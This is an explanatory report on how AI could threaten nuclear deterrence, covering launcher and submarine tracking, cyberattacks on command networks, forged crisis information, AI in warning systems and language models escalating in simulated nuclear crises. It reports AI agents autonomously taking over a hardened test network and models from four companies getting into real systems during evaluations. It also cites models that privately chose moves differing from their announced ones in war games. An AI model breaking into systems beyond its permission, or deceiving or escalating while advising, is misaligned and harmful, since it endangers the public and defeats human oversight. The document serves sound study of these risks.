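A hostile state could use AI to find nuclear weapons that depend on hiding, break into the network that carries warnings and orders, or feed false information to decision-makers. The search for hidden weapons matters most, though there is the least public evidence on it.

### Tracking missiles on land

China and Russia carry some of their long-range missiles on heavy trucks that can leave their garrisons in a crisis. India, Pakistan and North Korea also have mobile launchers, while the United States, Britain and France have none for their nuclear missiles. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, mobile launchers are easy to destroy if an attacker knows their current position, but extremely difficult to locate for long enough to strike.

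Tracking a mobile missile launcher takes several steps. Satellites, aircraft and listening posts collect images, radar echoes and radio signals. A classifier picks out objects that might be launchers. Other software works out which sightings from different sensors belong to the same vehicle, then predicts where it will go before the next sighting. AI could help with all of these steps, and it helps most with the volume of data, since no government employs enough analysts to study every picture of every road in Siberia.

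The sensors have blind spots that software cannot fill. Ordinary cameras don't work through cloud or in darkness. Radar does, but a satellite uses one radar mode to detect moving vehicles and another to image parked ones, so it can lose track of a launcher that keeps stopping and starting. A satellite in low orbit also passes out of view of a given road within minutes, so watching the road continuously takes a great many satellites. These are getting cheaper to launch. After adjusting for inflation, a million dollars put about 15 kilograms into low orbit in 1981 and 667 kilograms in 2018, according to *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

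Launcher crews' behaviour can also reveal their location. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) compares military tracking to the phone apps of American car insurers, which learn a customer's habits well enough to tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. A similar system might learn when a missile brigade's fuel arrives and which phones stop transmitting before an exercise. On New Year's Day 2023, a Ukrainian missile strike killed 89 Russian soldiers, and the Russian government said their phones had revealed their location. Launcher crews can leave their phones behind, but Shaw and colleagues point out that cameras, mobile networks and commercial suppliers around them still record what they do.

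How much a sighting is worth depends on its age. A vehicle that travels at speed v for time t after it was last seen could be anywhere in an area of

A = π × (v × t)²

At an illustrative speed of 50 km/h, the launcher could be anywhere in about 7,850 square kilometres after one hour, but in only about 218 after ten minutes. The search area grows with the square of the elapsed time, so one-sixth of the time leaves one thirty-sixth of the area. These figures somewhat overstate the area, because a heavy truck has to keep to roads and bridges that can bear its weight.

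Missiles also take time to arrive. Suppose an attacker tracks a launcher continuously until firing a missile at it, then loses track of it. If the missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, the launcher could by then be anywhere in an area of about 490 square kilometres. If it takes 30 minutes, the area is about 1,960 square kilometres. If a warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres (a figure invented for illustration), covering the area to destroy this one launcher would take at least 18 warheads in the first case and 70 in the second. To use fewer, the attacker would have to keep tracking the launcher during the flight and redirect the missile, or have aircraft or drones waiting nearby.

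Decoys make the attacker's task harder still. If 100 launchers shared the roads with 10,000 lorries that looked much like them from above, a classifier that caught 99% of the launchers and wrongly flagged 1% of the lorries would give the attacker 99 launchers and 100 lorries to hit. The defender can add dummy vehicles, tunnels and camouflage, and keep some disguises back for wartime so that nobody can train a classifier on them.

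### Tracking submarines

Seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so satellites cannot see a submarine at patrol depth. Hunters rely mainly on sound, which travels a long way underwater. But layers of different temperature bend sound away from listeners, and ships, storms and animals can drown it out. Hunters can also look for disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field or a wake on the surface, but magnetic sensors work only at short range and waves easily hide a wake.

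AI could help a navy find submarines by picking out a faint engine note from background noise, combining recordings from many underwater microphones and steering fleets of uncrewed boats. But it cannot recover a sound that never reached a microphone. Suppose each sensor can detect a submarine within 20 kilometres and the navy has to watch 10 million square kilometres of ocean. It would need about 8,000 sensors, even with no overlap between them. If better software doubled the range, it would need about 2,000, but it would still have to build, power and place them, and stop the other side from removing them.

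A lost submarine is also much harder to find again than a lost truck, because searchers may take far longer to return. At a slow five knots, a submarine could be anywhere in about 155,000 square kilometres after a day, an area roughly the size of England and Wales. A hunter does better to wait outside the submarine's port or in a narrow strait and follow it from there, which makes geography and quiet engines very important. China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol at a time, and CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* estimates that they are roughly 100 times noisier than American and Russian ones. The same listening software might therefore threaten China's submarines long before it threatened American ones.

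### Why a disarming strike has to be nearly perfect

A few surviving weapons can be enough to deter an attack. If an attacker strikes N launchers and has a probability p of destroying each one, independently of the others, then

expected survivors = N × (1 − p)

chance that at least one survives = 1 − pᴺ

The figures below assume 100 launchers and are illustrative.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
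|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | more than 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

Raising the chance from 90% to 99% would be a remarkable technical achievement. It would cut the expected survivors from ten to one, but the attacker would still be more likely than not to face at least one surviving launcher.

In a real war the outcomes would be correlated, because the same satellites, software and intelligence would guide every strike. Suppose the tracking system works perfectly 99 times in 100 and fails completely the other time, because the defender has found a disguise the classifier cannot recognise. Each launcher still has a 99% chance of destruction, and the expected number of survivors is still one. But the chance that any survive drops from 63% with independent strikes to 1%, and in that 1% of cases all 100 survive. Correlation makes total success more likely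 and failure much worse. The attacker would have trouble estimating the odds beforehand, since it cannot rehearse against disguises it has never seen.

One stolen code or hacked maintenance database could reveal all of a defender's launchers at once. A mixture of submarines, trucks and bombers that hide in different ways is therefore safer than an equal number of one kind.

An attacker with missile defences has less need to destroy every enemy missile in a first strike, because the defences may stop some of those that survive. If ten single-warhead missiles survive and the defences stop each with a probability of 80%, two get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is 89%. Better tracking and better interceptors are therefore more worrying together than either alone.

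### Attacks on launchers and bombers in 2025

Two operations in June 2025 gave planners new evidence of how vulnerable missile launchers and bombers are to attack. Until then, planners had relied heavily on the 1991 Gulf War, when American pilots struggled to find Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. Israel claims that its campaign against Iran destroyed 120 missile launchers, a third of Iran's pre-war force. According to CSIS, Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves of retaliation but only tens in later ones. Ukraine launched small drones from cargo trucks inside Russia and hit 40 aircraft. By some estimates, the attack damaged or destroyed up to 70% of Russia's working strategic bombers.

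Israel's attacks on Iran and Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers fell well short of disarming a nuclear power. By Israel's own figures, two thirds of Iran's launchers survived, even though Israel had spent years infiltrating the country and had smuggled in drones. Ukraine spent 18 months preparing and struck bombers in the open at known bases. CSIS attributes the results to intelligence, covert operations and precise weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence about AI. They do show that well-prepared attackers can destroy expensive, lightly protected forces without nuclear weapons.

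CSIS also used a published model to estimate how much of China's nuclear force would survive an American nuclear strike. It estimated that none of China's silo-based missiles would survive today, and no more than two or three would survive even if China filled its new silo fields with armed missiles over the next decade. More truck-mounted launchers would survive if China dispersed them in a crisis, but in the 2030s at most 22 would, with fewer than 30 working warheads. CSIS still thinks attempting such a strike would be dangerous for the United States, because it would need to hold many warheads back to deter Russia, its conventional missiles cannot reach the more remote silos, and it could not count on controlling the air over China.

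### Whether hiding can keep pace

The dispute over whether hidden nuclear forces can survive is older than today's AI. The Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, a sample research proposal, describes two camps. One expects missiles to keep getting more accurate and sensors more sensitive, so that hiding inevitably becomes harder. The other sees no built-in advantage for the attacker and thinks that even small arsenals can survive if their owners invest sensibly.

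Pessimists have new arguments because of AI. Bracken writes that AI, together with drones, satellites and hacked phones, can now help to track and destroy mobile targets, including submarines and missiles. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI-assisted research could give one country better detection, more precise missiles and effective missile defences. Its adversary might be unable to respond in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

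The optimists reply that defenders can also use AI to find the habits that give their launchers away, plan unpredictable routes and design decoys. Bracken himself observes that no technological advantage lasts long, because rivals copy it or find a counter. A desperate state could also change how it delivers its weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, mentions stealth bombers, torpedoes aimed at coastal targets, and weapons smuggled into the attacker's country in advance. Nikita Lalwani said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a fully disarming strike would require pinpointing every one of the adversary's nuclear weapons.

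Much of the disagreement is about speed and secrecy. A state can improve its software quickly and secretly, but it cannot install thousands of seabed sensors that way. For the next few years, states with quiet submarines and plenty of ocean to hide them in have good reason to trust their deterrent. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea have less reason to, because they depend more on land-based launchers. Columbia-class submarines will serve until late in the century, and nobody can responsibly promise that they will stay hidden that long. If AI greatly speeds up research and manufacturing, a confident judgement either way could go out of date while the submarines are still being built.

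### Breaking into the command network

An attacker that cannot find the weapons might try to block orders to them or corrupt the warnings that leaders receive. Modernisation is making American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) less isolated, and AI has made hacking cheaper.

The best recent public measurement comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of the target systems without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The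 older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

The test conditions made the task easier than attacking a well-run network. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that automated protection was running but no human or AI team responded to intrusions. One important Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked recent patches. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no real users.

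Isolated military systems differ from Zero Energy's network in more basic ways. The models began with a connection to the network, but an attacker would first have to get into a sealed system, perhaps through an insider or a piece of equipment. An agent would then have to work without steady instructions from outside. Zero Energy ran ordinary business software, whereas NC3 includes specialised and very old equipment that a model may have little information about. Taking control of a computer would also not give an attacker the codes that launch crews check before they act.

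The test may also understate the danger. The models worked alone and on small budgets. AISI did not measure how much they could help a skilled human attacker, and it expects that human guidance, better tools or more money could improve the results. An attacker may not need full control of an NC3 system, because a few minutes' delay or a doubtful reading could matter a great deal when the president has less than ten minutes to decide.

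Suppliers are probably the easier target. They make the software, chips, radios and spare parts, and many of them run office networks more like Zero Energy than a missile field. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models against current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Success on the easiest tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Large numbers protect launchers but make suppliers more vulnerable, because an intruder may need only one success. To use invented figures, if 200 suppliers each had a 1% chance of an undetected break-in in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 87%.

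An attacker could also disrupt NC3 without entering it, by disrupting the electricity, commercial telephone lines or transport it relies on. One expert told Shaw and colleagues, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it."

Real attacks are increasing, though so far they are less inventive than the laboratory results. In September a British official warned that AI favoured attackers because defenders could not use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Nobody had then seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of software patches. By November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Basic security therefore still stops many attacks.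 Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is also using AI defensively, in NC3 cybersecurity, although nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" to other military ones.

A break-in could be dangerous even if it did no damage. An intruder who is copying files from a warning network may look the same as one who is preparing to disable it, and the victim may have to guess the intruder's purpose during a crisis. If the intruder is an AI agent, the government using it may not have intended the break-in. Martin reported in September that models from four leading companies had got into real systems over the summer while evaluators were testing them, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. A spy agency's AI agent could unintentionally get into a nuclear network in much the same way.

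### False information in a crisis

An attacker could use forgery to influence a nuclear decision without getting into the network. Experts told Shaw and colleagues that an enemy might try to provoke retaliation for an attack that never happened, make the president doubt the warning of a real one, or make the president doubt that American or allied forces were ready, reliable or loyal. One method would be to impersonate a trusted adviser in a forged call or video, sent over an ordinary phone or social media. The study describes the possible result as "good decisions based on bad information".

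To fake a missile attack, a forger would have to deceive satellites and radar as well as produce a convincing video, because warning crews would check those sensors for the missiles. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistakenly sent the public an alert about an incoming missile, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. Many residents believed the alert, but military commanders could see that no missile was coming. An American president is therefore better protected against a fake attack than against false claims about what an enemy intends or has already done.

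False claims about nuclear threats and incidents have reached ministers and the public before. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan was also a nuclear power, after reading an invented story in which an Israeli official threatened to destroy Pakistan. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, people online claimed that an Indian strike had caused a radiation leak at a Pakistani nuclear site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had to say there had been none. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) states that India did attack infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons in that war, which would have made the rumour easier to believe.

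Neither rumour needed AI, and no government has publicly reported an AI forgery that affected a nuclear decision, so the danger is still largely theoretical. AI would let a forger produce many consistent pieces of false evidence at once, such as a video, a matching satellite picture and dozens of apparent witnesses. Officials could probably expose the forgeries, but perhaps not before crowds and television presenters were demanding a response.

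Shaw and colleagues warn that an enemy could also target people with nuclear duties, using commercial data to identify large numbers of them and send each one a tailored message on a personal phone. During a crisis, hundreds of officers might receive false warnings that their families were in danger. Armed forces screen nuclear staff for debts, disloyalty and poor judgement, but that screening was not designed for an enemy who can put pressure on reliable people.

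The best protection is a second channel that the forger does not control. Leaders can refuse to act on any message until someone has confirmed it over a secure line, and rival governments can use hotlines to deny a false report quickly. Both take time, but *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a meeting where a speaker argued that slow human communication can itself calm a crisis, and that faster decisions would remove this benefit.

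### How fear alone can do harm

A state may act as if its nuclear forces are vulnerable even when they are not. Governments keep their tracking methods and cyber tools secret, so a state that hears of a rival's breakthrough in AI has to guess what the breakthrough means for its own forces, and it tends to assume the worst out of caution.

One response to this threat is to build more weapons. A government that wants 20 launchers to survive any attack needs 40 if it believes that half would survive, but 200 if it comes to believe that AI has cut the share to one in ten. Its rival cannot be sure that the extra 160 launchers are only for retaliation. China is adding about 350 silo launchers by the 2030s. CSIS finds that Chinese writing consistently expresses a desire for a more survivable force, although it thinks that China has other motives too.

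Another response is to fire sooner. A crude model shows why. Let q be the probability, in a leader's judgement, that a warning of attack is genuine. Let C be the cost of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, and L the additional loss from waiting if the attack is real. Firing at once looks better when

q > C / (C + L)

In this illustration, C is 100. If most of the leader's weapons would survive, L might be 5, and the leader should wait unless the warning is at least 95% certain. If waiting would mean losing most of them, L might be 50, and the threshold falls to 67%. The leader's belief about L alone can lower the threshold, whatever the rival can actually do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the result as a move towards hair-trigger alert, in which states have to take increasingly ambiguous signs seriously. Some American writers have proposed automatic retaliation in response.

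The Soviet Union offers a partial precedent. In the early 1980s, its intelligence services used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and their officers abroad looked for signs of preparation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) links bias in this system to the scare of November 1983, when the Soviet Union put some nuclear forces on higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. But NATO was not planning to attack, so Soviet leaders were reacting largely to their own mistaken assessments.

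### Choices for doctrine

A government that takes these threats seriously has several options, and each has a price.

| Choice | How it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | Moves launchers, bombers and submarines away from known bases | Wears out crews and equipment, puts warheads on the road and may look like preparation for an attack |
| Higher alert | Gets weapons moving or ready to fire before a strike lands | Leaves less time to check a warning and raises the risk of accidents |
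| Lower alert | Gives leaders more time | Leaves more weapons exposed to a surprise attack |
| Deception | Fills the attacker's target list with decoys and false signals | Needs constant renewal as classifiers improve, and makes arms-control counts harder |
| Redundancy | Ensures that no single discovery or fault disables the whole force | Costs a great deal and adds suppliers that an intruder can attack |
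| Restraint | Limits the tracking, hacking or missile defences that a rival fears most | Gives up a possible advantage, and inspectors can hardly verify limits on software |

Restraint has worked before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that both sides would remain vulnerable to retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites it as evidence that states have to maintain mutual deterrence deliberately. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. However, it covered large radars and interceptors that satellites could see, while limits on tracking algorithms would be hard to verify because satellites cannot see software. A promise not to hack nuclear command networks would be just as hard to verify, but it would still give a government a clear instruction to pass to its own spies.

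The Arms Control Association wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time to recognise that a message is forged or that they have misread a break-in. But a government that expects to lose its weapons on the ground will resist, so its forces may need better protection first. CSIS suggests doing this without threatening anyone else's deterrent, for example through better protection for bomber bases and short-range interceptors that could defend missile silos but not cities. Decoys and dispersal would also protect forces without posing such a threat, provided the government practises dispersal regularly enough that rivals do not mistake it for preparation for war.

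Every improvement in American tracking makes it more attractive for China to plan to fire its missiles before American warheads arrive. Without such a plan, China's new silos would add little to its ability to retaliate. The United States would gain some ability to destroy Chinese missiles, but China has only three early-warning satellites and little experience of operating a warning system, and it would have very little time to correct a mistake.

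## Judging AI in nuclear warning and decision support

Nuclear-armed states can also use AI inside their own command systems. It could give leaders more time and clearer information, or mislead them before anyone has time to check its output. According to a 2018 RAND study cited in Calabria's *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (2026), an AI could be giving advice on nuclear matters by 2040. Officials are now looking at a shorter period. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025) describes an April 2025 workshop where more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society considered how AI could affect nuclear stability within five years.

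American intentions are only partly public. In 2024 General Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said the command was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernise NC3. Admiral Correll gave no details in his 2026 testimony. Hays (2026) reports in *On the Precipice* that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the parts of NC3 where people make the critical decisions.

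### Six jobs for AI

The examples in this table come from Hays, from the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* and from Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026).

| Job | What AI would do | Known use or plan | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Tell missile launches from sunlight, debris and faulty readings | Simple forms already in use; Northrop Grumman was developing new software for the Space Force in 2024 | Misreads an event unlike those in its training data |
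| Fusion of warnings | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one picture | The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans to develop it | Makes one error look like agreement between sensors |
| Intelligence summaries | Condense many reports into a few lines | Project Maven, begun in 2017, applies AI to surveillance data | Invents a fact or leaves out a doubt |
| Option planning | Draft strike options and forecast a rival's response | STRATCOM is exploring AI to speed up human decisions | Favours some options and hides others |
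| Communications routing | Send messages around jamming or damage | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing software agents that defend networks | Cuts off someone who should take part in the decision |
| Maintenance | Predict which equipment will fail | The agency that looks after American warheads uses AI to model how they age | Misses a fault or leaks design data |

Missile warning has always involved some automation. By the 1970s, American satellites were using software to distinguish a rocket's infrared trace from the background, according to Hays. Machine learning would extend that work. The Northrop Grumman software estimates whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Another program could compare a suspicious infrared trace with those of earlier launches, or detect when a sensor's readings resemble those of a broken one. Agahi points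 out that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so a good fault detector would be useful.

A language model could summarise hundreds of reports so that a commander doesn't have to read them all. It could also confidently state something false, which the Federation of American Scientists calls confabulation. Omissions would be harder to catch than false statements. If twelve analysts think a rival is preparing to attack and two think it is holding an exercise, a summary that reads "analysts expect an attack" invents nothing, but the president would never learn of the other explanation.

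In planning, AI might help most after a first strike, when officers would have to work out which weapons had survived and how to reach them over damaged networks. Software could combine satellite, radar and signals data much faster than the officers could, but they would have less chance to check its answer then than at any other time.

Hays sorts possible uses of AI by risk. His high-risk group includes launching weapons without human approval, judging threats with models that nobody can inspect, and giving crisis advice that people treat as authoritative because they are short of time. His medium-risk group includes helping with targeting, sorting information in command centres and automatically rerouting messages. Hays warns that rerouting could bypass a key decision-maker and so, in practice, pass authority to whoever was still connected.

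He classes the monitoring of warning sensors as low-risk, along with maintenance, which seems too generous. A program that wrongly reported a faulty radar during a real attack would discredit a true warning. Crews would have only minutes to discover the mistake, whereas engineers usually have days to catch a mistaken maintenance forecast about an antenna.

### How far to believe an alarm

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good sensor will produce mostly false alarms. Let *a* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance that a sensor detects a real attack, and *f* the chance that it raises a false alarm on a day without one. Then

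P(attack | alarm) = (a × d) / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 on a given day, and that the sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Ten million such days would include 1,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 990 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm would mean only a 9% chance of attack.

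If a second sensor were equally good and made its errors independently, both sensors would detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, but they would raise a false alarm on the same day only about ten times. If both reported an attack, the chance that it was real would be 99%.

If both feeds then pass through one AI layer that makes them err together on one day in 10,000, joint false alarms rise from ten to about 1,010. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is now only 49%, though the crews' screens look the same as before.

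The answer also depends heavily on how likely an attack was to begin with. The table below varies only that likelihood, using the same illustrative error rates.

| Chance of attack that day | One sensor raises an alarm | Two independent sensors agree | Two sensors agree through a shared AI layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 49% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 99% |

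A daily chance of 1 in 10,000 would mean an attack about every 27 years, so the top row may be closer to the truth in peacetime. In a severe crisis, leaders might reasonably move to the bottom row, partly on the basis of intelligence. If an AI summary convinced them that the chance was 1 in 100 when it was 1 in 10,000, they would think an alarm from the shared layer was 99% likely to be real, when the true probability was 49%. Using the same model to write the summary and interpret the sensors would be especially dangerous, because one error could corrupt both.

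In the earlier illustration of prompt retaliation, a leader needed a warning that was at least 95% certain, or 67% if waiting would mean losing most of the weapons. By either threshold, a 99% warning is enough to fire on and a 49% warning is not. A president who is told by officers that "two independent sensors agree", and doesn't know that both feeds went through the same software, could fire on a warning too uncertain to justify it.

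Ordinary testing could miss errors that sensors share. Suppose AI reduces each sensor's false alarms from ten days in 10,000 to two, and on one of those two days both sensors make the same error. An engineer who tested either sensor alone would find that the chance of attack given an alarm had risen from 9% to 33%, and would report a large improvement. But the chance of attack when both sensors raised an alarm would have fallen from 99% to 49%. Evaluators therefore need to test the whole warning chain as well as its parts.

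Software that rejects false tracks will also reject some real ones. If a filter cut one sensor's false alarms tenfold but discarded one in 20 of the attacks it would otherwise have caught, the chance that an alarm meant a real attack would rise from 9% to 48%. The share of attacks the sensor missed would also rise, from 1% to 6%. A state whose submarines could retaliate later can tolerate more missed attacks than one that relies on launching its silo missiles before they are hit. Engineers should not choose the filter's setting alone, because the right setting depends on the state's doctrine.

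### What went wrong in 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though he was not on board. Crews then contacted the radar and satellite sites directly, learned that none had detected a missile, and called off the alert within minutes.

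In the 1979 false alarm, several command centres saw the same attack on their displays because they all relied on the same computers. Two sensors might likewise agree only because the same AI layer processes their data. The crews found the error by checking the original sources directly. A classifier might not have helped, because the exercise data were meant to look like a real attack, but a program that compared the displays with the raw sensor reports could have caught the mistake at once. Hays lists AI training simulators among the low-risk uses, but judging by the 1979 false alarm, they are low-risk only if nothing from a simulator can reach a live display.

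On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then several more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. Soviet ground radars detected no missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket plumes.

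Petrov's reasoning fits the same arithmetic. Suppose a single alarm means a 9% chance of attack, as above, but only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while most false alarms would look like that. The chance then falls to about 0.1%. A modern classifier might have recognised the reflections if its training data had included sunlight at that angle. Petrov also considered whether the attack made sense, which a classifier would have had more trouble judging. As Agahi notes, a system can detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether one is a threat.

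### Whether people would catch the machine's mistake

A human check is much less useful if the person tends to accept the machine's output. Suppose an officer who examines the raw data independently rejects 90% of joint false alarms and never rejects a real attack. In the example of the shared AI layer, that officer's agreement would raise the probability that the attack is real from 49% to 91%. If automation bias led the officer to accept the machine's output without checking the data in eight cases out of ten, agreement would raise the probability only to 54%, though officials could still truthfully say that there was a human in the loop.

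Experiments have found this bias in less dangerous work. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared volunteers who did a simulated flying task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Volunteers with the aid missed events it failed to point out, and some followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

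Experience with AI seems to help people judge it, though a little experience may be worse than none. In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more prone to over-rely on it, a tendency that levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make warning crews overconfident in a system if it taught them how well the system works but not how it fails.

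Both experiments are good evidence that the bias exists, but neither used trained missile-warning officers, so they are a poor guide to how strong it would be in a command post. The Federation of American Scientists warns that decision-makers who trust a machine too much can end up merely watching it decide.

Military accidents add some evidence, though their causes can be hard to separate. Hays cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard, as a warning about automation that speeds up decisions. But the ship's system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They misread correct data under pressure, so the case is stronger evidence about the dangers of haste than about the dangers of trusting machines. Agahi gives a more recent example, from the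 2026 war against Iran, in which American forces used AI to help identify targets. A strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, and Agahi connects it with the danger of acting on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence.

Hays concludes that designers have to build human judgement into a system's displays and procedures. For example, a screen could show several explanations for an alarm, or several possible responses and their drawbacks, instead of a single recommendation for the operator to accept or reject. That would take longer to read, but Hays accepts the delay because he puts resilience ahead of speed.

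### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested what language models themselves choose in a nuclear crisis. The first studies used simple war games. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated conflicts between invented countries, in rare cases to nuclear use. The same year Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models could be more aggressive. Studies from 2026 use newer models and more elaborate designs.

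In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced its own move and then privately chose its actual move, which could differ. Both sides moved at once. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the game occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

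At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the game's accident rule pushed an already extreme move further. Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose it once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats rarely worked, and opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

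GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the effect of time is hard to separate from the effect of the storyline. The deadlines also differed from the one a president would face. The models had to avoid losing a war before the last turn, while a president would have to decide whether an attack had begun.

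*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a far larger and simpler test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country the model was advising and some of the wording. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

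The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose to use the weapons less than 2% of the time. The average rate was 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some of it may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies.

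The models' inconsistency is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use one as an adviser. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which a staff officer who asked only once would not see. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee restraint.

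In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether models' decisions changed with the language used. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Each model decided whether to launch 30 times in each of three situations and four languages. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of its English runs and none of its Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

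A further test kept the prompts in English and changed only the language in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to write out its analysis. The model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Adding the instruction to write out its analysis in English had raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. A military user might add a similar instruction hoping to get more careful advice.

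### From simulated leaders to real advisers

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, and its results depended enormously on the test.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of responses |
| Payne | Lead a country through a whole war game | 64% of games (tactical weapons) |
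| Touchent | Advise on the last move against a defenceless opponent | 93–100% of runs |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. For example, a player with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of 16-turn games. The rules of the games matter more. Touchent made launching the surest way to win, told the models that their leaders expected victory, and did not mention civilians. Payne's game also had winners and losers. A language model trained on human writing may treat such a task as a game, as a person would.

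These percentages therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a real AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. A military system would have its own instructions, data and tools, and would work among people who could disagree with it. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to the same questions, so they cannot show that the models were more warlike than people. They stress that their findings hold only for the model versions they tested, which are no longer new.

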